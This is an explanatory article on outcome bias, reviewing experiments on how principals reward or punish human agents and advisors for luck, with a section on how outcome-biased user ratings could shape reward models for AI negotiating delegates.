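# Outcome bias in how principals rate negotiating agents, advisors and AI delegates

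## What is outcome bias, and how can it enter the rating of an agent?

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result gives the judge no new information about the choice. Psychologists have studied it under that name since the 1980s. It can affect anyone who hires someone else to decide or bargain, because they usually rate that person's work after learning the result.

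Suppose a homeowner is selling through an agent, and a buyer offers $400,000, a fair price for the house. The agent sees an 80% chance that the buyer will respond to a refusal by offering $420,000, and a 20% chance that the buyer will walk away and the house will later sell for $380,000. Refusing is worth 0.8 × $420,000 + 0.2 × $380,000 = $412,000 on average. The agent shows the seller these figures and refuses the offer. The seller praises the agent's negotiating if the buyer comes back, but complains that the agent gambled away a good offer if the buyer leaves. The agent did the same thing in both cases, for the same reasons, on odds that the seller had seen. A seller who badly needed a guaranteed $400,000 could fairly object to the refusal, but that objection would be just as strong if the buyer came back.

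The seller here is the *principal*, the person who bears the result of what someone else decides or negotiates for them. That someone else is the *agent*, which can be a human or a machine. An AI system that negotiates or transacts for a principal is an *AI delegate*. *Decision quality* is how good a choice was for the principal, given what the agent could have known when making it. According to *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, a fair judge considers information the decision maker failed to obtain as well as what they knew. An agent who never asked whether the buyer was looking at other houses may therefore deserve a low mark, and the mark should be just as low if the buyer happens to return. *Outcome bias* is letting a result change one's judgement of a decision when the result reveals nothing new about how good the decision was.

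Using the result to rate a decision is a bias only if the result tells the judge nothing new. In most real sales the agent knows things that the seller doesn't, so a lost buyer is some evidence that the agent misjudged. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, call such private knowledge "actor information" and accept that people can reasonably use results to guess at it. Results can also be useful for the next decision, as when someone draws cards from a deck of unknown make-up and learns about the deck. Neither reason applies to a judge who knows the odds and every relevant fact the decision maker had.

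### Hindsight, commissions and blame

A seller whose buyer walked away might also say that anyone could have seen it coming. This is *hindsight bias*, an exaggerated sense of how foreseeable the result was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. People who knew how a story had ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias with the example of a surgeon whose patient dies after a risky operation. An observer with hindsight bias overrates how predictable the death was, while one with outcome bias thinks worse of the decision to operate or of the surgeon's competence.

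Hindsight bias can contribute to outcome bias, though how much seems to depend on what people are judging. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, told 169 participants about a farmer who skipped flood protection for her workers' lodgings. In one version the river stayed low, and in the other a flood killed a worker and his two children. Participants who read about the flood thought it had been more likely, thought the farmer more negligent and blamed her more. The shifts in perceived likelihood and negligence accounted for nearly all of the extra blame, but only about a third of the extra punishment that participants wanted. Blank and colleagues found a different pattern when they surveyed 282 people in Britain and Germany about the decision to give London the 2012 Olympics. Respondents who thought the Games had gone well rated the decision more highly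 (correlations of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany), but a sense that the success had been foreseeable explained almost none of that link. This evidence is only correlational, and someone who liked London would have rated both the Games and the decision highly.

If the seller's agent writes down the 80% estimate beforehand, it is harder for the seller to claim later that the buyer was obviously going to leave. But the seller could still accept the estimate and call the refusal a bad decision.

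Paying an agent less for a worse result isn't outcome bias when the contract ties pay to results. With a 3% commission, the agent earns $12,600 on a $420,000 sale and $11,400 on a $380,000 one. A seller who pays the smaller sum isn't judging the agent, because the two agreed in advance to share the risk. Outcome bias concerns the seller's later decisions, such as how to review the agent, whether to recommend them to a neighbour and whether to hire them again. Even in these decisions, a principal might have good reason to judge by results, such as keeping agents diligent when nobody can watch them. Baron and Hershey had a similar reason for asking people about the quality of the thinking rather than about blame or punishment, since harsher penalties for worse consequences may set a clearer precedent for others.

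### The standard test

To isolate outcome bias, researchers describe a decision and everything the decision maker knew, including the odds, and vary only the outcome. Any difference in the ratings must then come from the outcome. Baron and Hershey ran five experiments with this design.

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. Every student read one version in which the operation succeeded and another, placed well apart in the questionnaire, in which the man died. Across seven such pairs of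 cases, students rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. In the rest they gave equal ratings, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the design probably understates the effect.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight of these students whether results *should* count. One was unsure and seven said no, although those seven had let results count in their ratings. Four of the eight also denied having let results count, but their ratings favoured success by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

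Readers of a medical story may suspect that the doctor knew more than they were told, so the third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, with decisions rated from −30 to 30. A man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Forty students gave his decision to gamble a mean rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the safe $200, his rating was 15.1 if he then learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won. The students were comparing his result with a *reference point*, the result against which a judge measures the actual one. Here it was what the other choice would have brought. Similarly, a home seller may be content with $400,000 until an identical house next door sells for $430,000.

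Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment addressed the possibility that students took "bad decision" to mean a decision that ended badly, and so thought they were being asked about results. Baron and Hershey told 29 students that the physician only made the choice and that other staff carried out the procedure, and they analysed ratings only from students who said at the end that results were irrelevant. The bias shrank but remained, at 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. The same students also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave 3.4 points more after a success. That effect is small, but principals rely on forecasts of competence when choosing an agent for next time.

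The fifth experiment comes closest to hiring. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in Baron's course on decision making to imagine that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was an ordinary pack with equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown proportions. The classmate chose twice, switching decks the second time, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after reading this, the students stated how much they would pay, or want to be paid, to let the classmate choose again.

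| What the classmate did | Result | More willing to delegate | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery deck, then ordinary | Won | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery deck, then ordinary | Lost | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck, then mystery | Won | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck, then mystery | Lost | 2 | 8 | 16 |

In the top two rows, students moved towards the winner even though the loser had made the better decision. A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to think that it holds many red cards, so a classmate who had just won with it should have stayed, while one who had just lost with it was right to switch. Each student saw only one version, so nobody could compare a winning story with a losing one. The stakes were imaginary, but later experiments with paid principals and agents showed what happens when the money is real.

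The reason people do this is less clear. Baron and Hershey mainly suggest that people take a useful rule of thumb, "bad result, bad decision", and apply it to cases where it no longer holds. They also suspected that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. When they measured how much weight students gave to each argument, the results supported this idea for some sets of cases but not others, so it explains at most part of the effect. A few students seemed to treat luck as a personal trait; one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

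### The replication

Twenty students are too few to show how large the bias is. Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong reran the heart-surgery case on a much larger scale: Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, recruited online participants, registered their predictions in advance and analysed 692 responses. Each participant read a single version, in which either the physician or the patient chose the operation and it either succeeded or failed. The mean ratings, on the same scale from −3 to 3, were these:

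| Study | Physician chose: success | Physician chose: failure | Patient chose: success | Patient chose: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

In the replication, the gap is 1.10 standard deviations for the physician's decision (Cohen's *d*, 95% interval 0.94 to 1.26) and 0.77 for the patient's (0.62 to 0.93). Both are large or close to it by the usual conventions. They aren't directly comparable with the 1988 figures, because people who see both versions tend to make their answers consistent. Participants also had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate anything, which may have made them think more about the result. Neither study included a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so we can't tell from them whether success raises ratings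 or failure lowers them.

The 1988 pattern, in which people reject a standard and then apply it, reappeared in 2023 only in a small minority. Most of the 2023 participants said that results should count, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people, about 6%, said that they should not. (The paper's discussion at one point mistakenly describes these 44 as the people who thought results important.) Those 44 were biased too, by 0.64 standard deviations, though the interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08. The question came after the rating, so some participants may have been defending what they had just done. Still, many principals would probably say that they ought to rate by results, and it would be rash to assume that most would be embarrassed to learn that they do.

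### How ratings train an AI model

An AI delegate can face such judges while developers are still shaping its behaviour. *Feedback training* means adjusting an AI model so that it produces more of the behaviour that people rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers often collect comparisons because, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. Asking a person about every attempt would be too expensive, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the human choices. It gives each response a score *r*. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores give a 50% chance and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. The developers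 then adjust the AI model step by step towards higher scores. They also apply a penalty, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for drifting too far from the starting model.

Ordinary users can also be the judges, instead of paid annotators. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta on the heart emojis that users attach to chatbot messages, which they did for only about one message in a thousand. The model estimated the chance that a reply would earn a heart, based on the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. That estimate was one of three scores used to train the chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

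Neither company was training a negotiator in this work, so extending it to a finished deal is an inference. Suppose the home seller uses an AI delegate, which refuses the $400,000 on Monday, and the buyer's answer arrives on Thursday. A thumbs-up on Monday can reflect only the refusal and the odds, but most users would probably click on Thursday, when the price can also influence them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's chat models, describes users who often skip the thumbs-up on early clarifying questions and react to the final, concrete answer. If developers apply Thursday's rating to the whole negotiation, the refusal's label depends on whether the buyer came back, and a reward model fitted to those labels is fitted to the seller's outcome bias as well as the seller's preferences. Paid annotators could introduce the same bias. If they compare two transcripts in which delegates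 refused the same offer on the same odds, they may well prefer the one that ended at $420,000 to the one that ended at $380,000.

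## How far does luck move ratings when the decision is in plain view?

Baron and Hershey's students judged imaginary doctors and gamblers, and faced no consequences for being unfair. Economists have since run similar tests in which principals and agents earn real money from each other's choices. The principal sees exactly what the agent did and knows the odds. A die or a computer then determines the result, but the result still changes what principals pay, how heavily they punish and what people expect of the agent in future.

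### Rewarding an agent who invests

At Tilburg University in the Netherlands, 134 students played an investment game in fixed pairs for five rounds. The principal started each round with 100 points, and the agent decided how many of them to put into a gamble. The gamble had a one-in-three chance of returning the stake plus 250% and otherwise lost the stake, so each point invested gained a sixth of a point on average. Both players also received a separate 100 points, and the principal could give any of theirs to the agent as a reward. A point was worth one euro cent.

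Some principals chose the reward after learning how the gamble had turned out, while others chose it beforehand, knowing only how much the agent had invested.

| When the principal chose the reward | Average reward if the gamble won | Average reward if it lost |
|---|---|---|
| After learning the result | 28.78 | 10.54 |
| Before learning the result | 18.72 | 18.94 |

Because the same agent would invest for them again, principals had a selfish reason to reward the level of risk they liked, but not to reward a lucky draw. Yet a win still added 16.6 points to the reward, controlling for the amount invested. After a win, principals also gave 0.46 points more for each extra point the agent had put at risk, whereas after a loss the amount at risk made no detectable difference. It also didn't reliably matter to principals who chose the reward before the draw.

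### Is the principal just sharing the winnings?

A principal who has won may feel it's only fair to share. In a standard model of fairness, people lose β units of satisfaction for every point they are ahead of someone else. A principal who gives the agent one point loses that point but narrows the gap by two, so the principal will keep giving until the two are level if β is above 0.5, and give nothing if it is below. Suppose the agent invests 40 points. If the gamble wins, the principal has 300 points to the agent's 100 and should hand over 100. If it loses, the principal has 160 and should hand over 30. If the agent had invested 80 and lost, the principal would have only 120 and should hand over 10.

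Sharing can therefore produce higher rewards after a win, but it also implies that rewards after a loss shrink as the investment grows, and they didn't. The researchers found that they would have to assume mostly high values of β to explain the rewards after wins and mostly low values to explain those after losses, even though chance decided which principals won. They accept that fairness may still have affected how much principals gave once a win had put them in the mood to give.

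In their second experiment, participants had no money to share. The 297 Americans, recruited online, read about a financial adviser who had put either $1,500 or $8,500 of the reader's $10,000 into the same gamble. Each person read one version, in which the gamble won, lost or was still undecided. Those who learned the result rated their satisfaction with the decision and with the outcome in separate questions, worded so that the two were hard to confuse. People still rated the decision more highly after a win, at both levels of investment. People who didn't know the result disliked the $8,500 investment, giving it 2.39 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.39 for the $1,500 investment.

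People might also form an opinion of a risk only after seeing the result. A third experiment, at Heidelberg University, was designed to rule this out. Its 162 principals first said what share of their money each of five strategy labels implied, from very conservative to aggressive growth. They then chose one of the strategies before the agent invested €10 for them. Each principal saw the request, the investment and the result together, and sent the agent one of four messages, from very dissatisfied to very satisfied with the decision.

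On a scale where zero is neutral, agents who followed the request and lost got an average rating of 0.6, while agents who departed from it and won got 1.1. Following the request made a significant difference only when the gamble lost, and even agents who ignored it and lost got a roughly neutral −0.2. Nobody told the principals outright whether the agent had complied, and the labels were vague enough that some principals may have overlooked a mismatch. That could explain why compliance had little effect on ratings, but it doesn't explain the large effect of a random draw.

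Mukherjee and Tracy (2022), in *Agency, Benevolence and Justice*, asked uninvolved people which risky prospects an agent ought to choose for a principal. Agents tended to choose the prospects these people approved of, but principals based the agents' bonuses on how the prospect turned out, not on whether the agent had chosen properly.

### Blame for a gamble the agent refused

A cleaner way to rule out sharing is to keep the principal's payoff fixed while luck varies. *Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) did this with students at the University of Minnesota. In each of ten rounds, an agent chose between a lottery and a certain payment for a principal they hadn't met before. In one round, the choice was between $9 for certain and a 25% chance of $30. The experimenter then rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone, so the principal learned how the lottery would have ended even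 if the agent had turned it down. The principal could then divide up to $15 of the experimenter's money between the agent and a randomly chosen other agent, but could keep none of it.

When the agent had chosen the lottery, principals gave the agent $4.42 more after a win than after a loss, allowing for the odds and the payoffs. When the agent had chosen the certain payment, the principal received the same amount whatever the die showed, but principals still gave the agent $1.67 less if the lottery would have won, because they were using what they had missed as their reference point.

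Principals did reward the agent's choice itself, paying about 49 cents more for each extra dollar it was worth on average compared with the alternative. The $1.67 gap was therefore as large as the reward for a choice worth $3.40 more, and the two options never differed by more than $4.50.

The study included a second recipient to test whether disappointed principals became less generous to everyone. They held their own agent responsible instead, and moved money from the agent to the second recipient. When the agent had played safe, the second recipient received about $1.83 more if the lottery would have won than if it would have lost.

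Participants may also guess what the researchers are looking for and supply it (*experimenter demand*), especially when doing so is free. Mentioning a result at all could seem like a hint to use it. Gurdal and colleagues therefore ran two more versions with 250 new students. Each dollar given cost the principal a dollar in one version and 33 cents in the other. Principals gave less overall, but an agent who had played safe still received more if the lottery would have lost than if it would have won, by $0.79 in the first version and $1.07 in the second. Over 25 rounds, the effect didn't fade with practice and, if anything, grew. Some participants may have paid to please the experimenter, but that explanation becomes less convincing as the cost mounts.

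### Punishing effort that the principal can see

People can reasonably disagree about how much risk an agent should take. *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) used a simpler measure of what the agent had done for the principal. In its game, a principal won $6 if a six-sided die showed one of their winning numbers. The principal began with one winning number, and the agent could buy up to four more at 50 cents each. After seeing how many the agent had bought, the principal could cut the agent's earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar cut. The players were students in Arkansas and California, who changed partners at random after each of 13 rounds and so had no reputation to protect.

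When principals also saw the die, a win reduced the punishment by 67 cents, while each number the agent had bought reduced it by 36 cents. Bad luck increased an agent's punishment by almost as much as buying two fewer numbers, or 1.4 standard deviations of effort.

When principals had to decide before seeing the die, each number bought reduced the punishment by 57 cents. Brownback and Kuhn conclude that luck had been distracting principals from effort. They write in their introduction that punishment is twice as responsive to effort without the die, but they estimate an increase of only 58%, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08, or 0.13 in a stricter test).

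Some of that difference is also arithmetic. Each number bought raises the chance of a win by a sixth, and a win saves the agent 67 cents, so each number is worth another 11 cents on average. An agent facing a fully informed principal saves 47 cents by buying a number, and one facing a principal who hasn't seen the die saves 57. A number costs 50 cents, so on these estimates a selfish agent would buy numbers only if the principal judged before the roll, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that. Loewenfeld has since tested directly how agents respond to outcome-biased rewards.

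The evidence that misdirected punishment affects what agents do is firmer. Agents who had bought fewer than four numbers bought 0.12 more in the next round for every dollar of punishment. Agents who had bought all four and were punished anyway bought about 0.2 fewer.

### Who wants to see the die?

Principals could avoid the bias by not looking at the result until they have judged the agent. In Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, some principals learned how many numbers the agent had bought, and could then look at the die before choosing a punishment or wait until the end of the round. Looking early sometimes cost them 25 cents, sometimes cost nothing and sometimes earned them 25 cents.

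About 90% of principals looked at the die when it was free, and 30% paid to look. Curiosity alone doesn't seem to explain this, because principals looked somewhat more often when the agent had bought no numbers or all four, when the result was easiest to guess. Having the choice also didn't make principals more attentive to effort. Each number the agent bought reduced the punishment by only 7 cents, less than when principals saw the die automatically.

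Agents understood the bias better. When Brownback and Kuhn let them decide whether the principal would see the die before punishing, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses. To reveal a win, 64% paid a 25-cent charge, and 40% gave up a 25-cent payment to keep a loss hidden. Revealing a win cut the punishment by 44 cents compared with keeping it hidden. Revealing a loss made no clear difference, perhaps because principals assumed a hidden result was bad. Most agents said afterwards that they had expected principals to punish them less after good luck.

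Luck also swayed outsiders who had no stake in the outcome. Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online to punish agents at their own expense, and applied some of their decisions to real agents in the laboratory. The outsiders punished less than principals did, but luck mattered just as much relative to effort, with bad luck again counting like a fall in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. Having no stake, they can't have been acting on personal disappointment. They were also poorer than both players whatever the die showed, so a dislike of inequality could explain their behaviour only if they gave up money to narrow a gap between two richer strangers.

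Other outsiders could choose whether to see the die or judge without knowing the result. When looking was free, 72% looked, and when there was a charge, 22% paid it. Outsiders were less eager to look than principals were.

### Why isn't seeing the decision enough?

Gurdal and colleagues argue that principals are applying a rule that works well for hiring experts. Suppose an owner hires an expert to choose between a safe asset and a gamble. The expert can study the gamble first, but the owner can't see whether they do. If the expert's pay depends only on which option they pick, they have no reason to study. In the simplest version of the model, the best contract pays the expert only when their choice turns out to be the better one, meaning they picked the gamble and it won, or they picked the safe asset and the gamble would have lost.

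The two payments also have to stop the expert from skipping the study and always picking the same option. If the gamble wins with probability P, this requires:

P × (pay for a winning gamble) = (1 − P) × (pay for a safe choice when the gamble loses)

With a 25% chance of winning, a successful gamble must earn the expert three times as much as a well-timed safe choice. Under this contract, the owner withholds pay after a bad result, even though they can work out that the expert did study, because paying anyway would give the next expert no reason to study.

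Gurdal and colleagues, following the game theorist Roger Myerson, suggest that people treat an unfamiliar situation as the closest familiar one. In daily life, a principal rarely sees how much care an agent took, so on this account students in a laboratory respond as though something were hidden there too. This would explain why the students penalised an agent who had chosen the safe option when the lottery would have won.

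Other theories could explain that as well, including a simple dislike of missing out. More distinctively, the formula predicts that the ratio of pay for a winning gamble to pay for a well-timed safe choice should fall as winning becomes more likely. It did fall in the version where giving was free, but the ratio of average payments ranged only from about 0.8 to 1.8, whereas the formula implies a range from one third to three. In the two costly versions, the relationship was unclear when Gurdal and colleagues used all the available rounds. Principals may well have followed some loose version of the experts' rule, but these results don't show that they followed the contract in detail.

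Brownback and Kuhn suggest that people make a different mistake, which is to count the same evidence twice. A win is some evidence that the agent bought many numbers, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows how many the agent bought. If that person still treats the win as separate evidence, they will think too well of the agent's general character.

They illustrate this with a judge who starts by thinking an agent's average purchase is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4 numbers. If the agent buys two numbers, the judge should estimate the average at 2, whatever the die shows. A judge who also counts the result will estimate about 2.06 after a win and 1.94 after a loss.

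To test this, Brownback and Kuhn showed 100 people single rounds from the earlier sessions and paid them for accurate guesses of the agent's average over all 13 rounds. Guesses were 0.16 numbers higher when the principal had won, close to the 0.12 gap in the example, so people do think better of lucky agents. But beliefs about an agent's usual effort can't fully explain the punishments, because luck shifted guesses by as much as a quarter of a standard deviation of effort and outsiders' punishments by as much as 1.4 standard deviations.

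### Paying for a lucky streak

The same kind of belief can form when there is no effort or skill to misjudge. Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, asked 378 students in Thailand and Singapore to bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins and took turns flipping them. Each student had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one flip, and could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before betting. Those who didn't pay opened it for free after the flip, so everyone could see whether each prediction was correct.

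Powdthavee and Riyanto distributed the predictions so that about half the students would see a correct one in the first round, about a quarter would see two in a row, and so on. By the end of the fourth round, 23 students had seen nothing but correct predictions. Only 55 students paid for the first prediction, before there was any track record. After a short run of correct predictions, students became willing to pay for the next one, even though they were betting on a coin flip.

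These students could see that the coin was fair, but nobody told them where the predictions came from. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024), in *When Transparency Fails*, tested the effect of telling people this in an experiment with 750 participants in Singapore. Explaining that the predictions were random made people less willing to pay after a lucky streak. The explanation worked less well when the money went to charity, perhaps because people half hoped that a good deed would keep the streak going. Knowing the odds was evidently not enough for many students in the first experiment, and some of their mistake came from not knowing how the "expert" worked.

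The comparison with a negotiating agent is loose, because an envelope makes no decision that a principal could inspect. But like a principal after a successful deal, the students had to choose whether to pay for the same help again.

### Does good luck or bad luck count for more?

Gurdal and colleagues called their finding blame, but they acknowledge that they can't distinguish blame from weaker praise. Like the medical studies, their study had no group that judged without knowing the outcome.

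The Tilburg game included a group of principals who didn't know the result. Compared with that group, a win raised the average reward by 9.92 points and a loss lowered it by 8.32. The two shifts did not differ significantly in size. In the online experiment with the financial adviser, however, a win improved ratings of the decision considerably, while a loss lowered them only modestly. For the cautious investment, the loss had no significant effect. The researchers concluded that principals accept a decision if either the choice or the result seems to justify it, and they doubted that blame was the main cause of the bias.

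For the $8,500 investment, some of the imbalance may come from the rating scale. People who didn't know the result rated it 2.39 out of 7, which left much more room for a win to raise the rating than for a loss to lower it. The scale can't explain the imbalance for the cautious investment, because people who didn't know the result rated it 4.39, which left more room to fall than to rise.

The odds may do more to explain why a win moves ratings further than a loss. The gamble in these experiments won only a third of the time. Suppose that principals who don't know the result give the average of their ratings after a win and after a loss, weighted by the chance of each. That average would be closer to the rating for a loss, so a win would move the rating twice as far as a loss, even if principals had no special fondness for good news. In the Tilburg game, the weighted average is 16.6 points,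 not far below the 18.9 that principals paid when they didn't know the result.

Brownback and Kuhn's estimates fit the idea that the rarer result moves the judgement more, though they are imprecise and the comparisons are between different groups of principals. The agent's purchases changed the odds of winning. If the agent had bought two numbers, the principal had an even chance. The estimated punishment was about $1.27 after a loss, $0.60 after a win and $1.00 when the principal didn't know the result, so good and bad luck moved it by similar amounts. If the agent had bought none, the chance of a win was one in six, and principals who didn't know the result punished at least as heavily as those who knew they had lost.

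This also makes it harder to use the imbalance as evidence against the experts' rule that Gurdal and colleagues proposed. Under their formula, a successful gamble with a one-in-three chance of winning earns twice the pay of a well-timed safe choice, so large rewards for unlikely wins are part of the theory, even if "blame" doesn't describe them well.

de Oliveira, Smith and Spraggon (2017), in *Reward the lucky?*, reached the opposite conclusion about good luck. One player invested on behalf of another, who then decided what bonus to give for each possible result. Lucky agents received no extra bonus, while unlucky ones lost some of theirs. But the comparison group in this experiment consisted of players whose result had come about at random, without anyone choosing for them. The Tilburg researchers compared agents with known results to agents whose results were still unknown. de Oliveira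 and colleagues measured what changes when there is someone to hold responsible, and they found that having chosen for another person tended to reduce an agent's bonus in general. A lucky agent could therefore do better than an unlucky one and still get no credit for the luck.

Researchers could settle the disagreement by giving principals a gamble that usually wins and collecting ratings before and after the result. Wins should still move the ratings more if people respond more to good news, but the occasional loss should move them more if the odds explain the difference.

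## Are employees, executives and fund managers rewarded for luck, and is that a mistake?

Unlike principals in the laboratory, those at work seldom see what the agent did or know the odds. A sales manager doesn't sit in on every call, and a company's directors can't see how the year would have gone under a different chief executive, so results may be the best evidence they have of how well someone worked. To establish outcome bias, researchers have to show both that lucky people earn more or keep their jobs longer and that the principal could have recognised the luck and discounted it.

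### What a good result can tell a principal

Suppose a homeowner can't see whether their agent prepared for a sale by studying recent prices and finding out what else the buyer was looking at. The homeowner thinks it equally likely that the agent did or didn't. A prepared agent gets a good price in 70% of sales, and an unprepared one in 40%. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the agent prepared, given a good price, is:

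(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 64%

After a poor price, the same calculation gives 0.15 / 0.45, or about 33%. The homeowner should think better of an agent who got a good price, and doing so is not biased.

Now suppose the homeowner watched the agent do all this work. The chance that the agent prepared is 100% both before and after the sale, whatever the price, so a homeowner who rates the preparation lower because the price was poor is making a mistake. If the homeowner has instead seen only some of the agent's notes and is 90% sure that the agent prepared, that should rise to 94% after a good price and fall to 82% after a poor one. The gap between these two estimates is 12 percentage points, down from 30, because the homeowner knew more about the agent's preparation before the sale.

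A homeowner who watched the agent prepare may still not know how persuasive the agent is with buyers. A good price is some evidence of that, even if it is useless for judging the preparation. In experiments with dice, the result can't be evidence of skill, because no agent can be good at making a die land on a particular number.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when it is justified to judge a decision by its result. Although they had earlier found evidence of outcome bias themselves, they criticised other research for failing to show that judging by results was a bias. Lipshitz, who had studied how Israeli officers judge a colleague's decision, replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995). He called their argument a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of arguing that because rain makes the grass wet and the grass is wet, it must have rained.

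The comparison is apt, but it doesn't damage the argument much. Wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, but it makes it more likely that it did, as long as grass is wet more often after rain than at other times. The homeowner's calculation works the same way. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether they are biased. This is reasonable, and much of the field evidence is best read that way. *The outcome effect*, a review by Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013), addresses the practical problem of getting evaluators to use the relevant information in a result and ignore the rest.

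### Why pay might follow results anyway

A principal can have good reason to pay by results even when they learn nothing from those results. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an agent who dislikes effort and risk, and whose effort the principal can't see. Fixed pay would protect the agent from bad luck but give them no reason to work hard. Pay that depends on results gives them a reason but exposes them to luck, and they will want compensation for that.

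Holmstrom worked out the best compromise. If the principal doesn't mind risk, pay *s* for a given result should satisfy:

1 / U′(s) = k + m × (f_a / f)

Here U′(s) is how much the agent values one more dollar when they already earn *s*, and k and m are positive constants. The chance of that result is f, and f_a is how much that chance would change if the agent worked slightly harder. Pay should therefore be higher for results that extra effort makes more likely and lower for results it makes less likely.

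In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner can see the effort, the best contract pays a fixed 0.25, and the machine runs for an average of 1 unit of time. If the owner sees only the running time *x*, the best contract pays (x/2 + 1/4)². The repairman then earns about 0.06 if the machine breaks down at once, 0.25 if it runs for 0.5 units and 1 if it runs for 1.5 units. He also works half as hard as when the owner can see his effort, so the machine runs for half as long on average.

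Strictly speaking, the owner can work out how hard the repairman worked, and pays less after a bad result only to preserve the incentive. The same is true of the experts' contract that Gurdal and colleagues used to explain blame. Holmstrom accepts in a footnote that the owner learns nothing about the repairman from the result, but he thinks that people in practice do reason as if the result revealed the effort.

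The paper's main finding is now known as the *informativeness principle*. Holmstrom proved that using information besides the result in the contract, such as a supervisor's report, can make both sides better off if, and only if, that information adds to what the result already shows about the agent's effort. Even very unreliable information can be worth using if it costs nothing to collect.

He extends the repairman example to a machine that can also break down because of a part the repairman doesn't look after. If the owner can find out which part failed, the repairman should earn more when it was the other part. His pay should still rise with the running time in that case, because his own parts lasted at least that long. Holmstrom similarly argues that farm workers should share the loss when a natural disaster destroys the crop, but shouldn't otherwise be held responsible.

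The principle also means that pay shouldn't depend on pure noise. Suppose the owner tosses a coin and pays the repairman $100 for heads and nothing for tails. Given the attitude to risk that Holmstrom assumes, the repairman would be just as happy with a certain $25. Switching would save the owner $25 on average, and the repairman would work just as hard. Economists test this prediction in the field by checking whether rewards follow luck.

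Later work has qualified the principle. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb point out that the original proof considers only whether the agent might work slightly more or slightly less. If the agent is instead tempted to do no work at all, information that detects slight slacking may be worthless. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, information that helps to identify effort more generally is still valuable, except in rare cases where the numbers coincide exactly.

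### Footballers, coaches and club boards

A few centimetres can decide whether a shot that hits the goalpost goes in. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, used such shots to separate luck from skill. They collected more than 13,000 shots that hit the post or crossbar, of which 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away, according to The Conversation's *Skill vs luck*. They then compared goals with misses struck from within 45 centimetres of the same spot.

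Players who scored had performed no better on average than players who didn't, according to Page's university, the University of Technology Sydney (2019). But their coaches gave them significantly more playing time in the next match, and journalists and fans rated them more highly. *Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) notes in its review of earlier work that the scorers were also more likely to start the next match. Better play after the goal doesn't explain the extra playing time.

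The playing time is stronger evidence of a mistake than the ratings are. Some journalists may think a match rating should give credit for all goals, even lucky ones. But a coach choosing a team for the next match has no reason to consider a lucky bounce in the last one. The coach also saw the shot, and probably sees the player train most days. Encouraging effort doesn't justify rewarding the bounce either. Under the informativeness principle, the coach should ignore it, because it adds no information about effort beyond what the shot itself gave.

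A goal off the post helped players more if they were still establishing themselves, and also if it was critical to the result of the match. Coaches know less about newcomers, so it would make sense to learn more from a newcomer's goal if goals off the post were evidence of skill. Since they aren't, coaches seem to be applying a sensible habit to the wrong evidence. The effect of the goal's importance is harder to justify, because a shot that wins a match shows no more skill than the same shot in a match already won.

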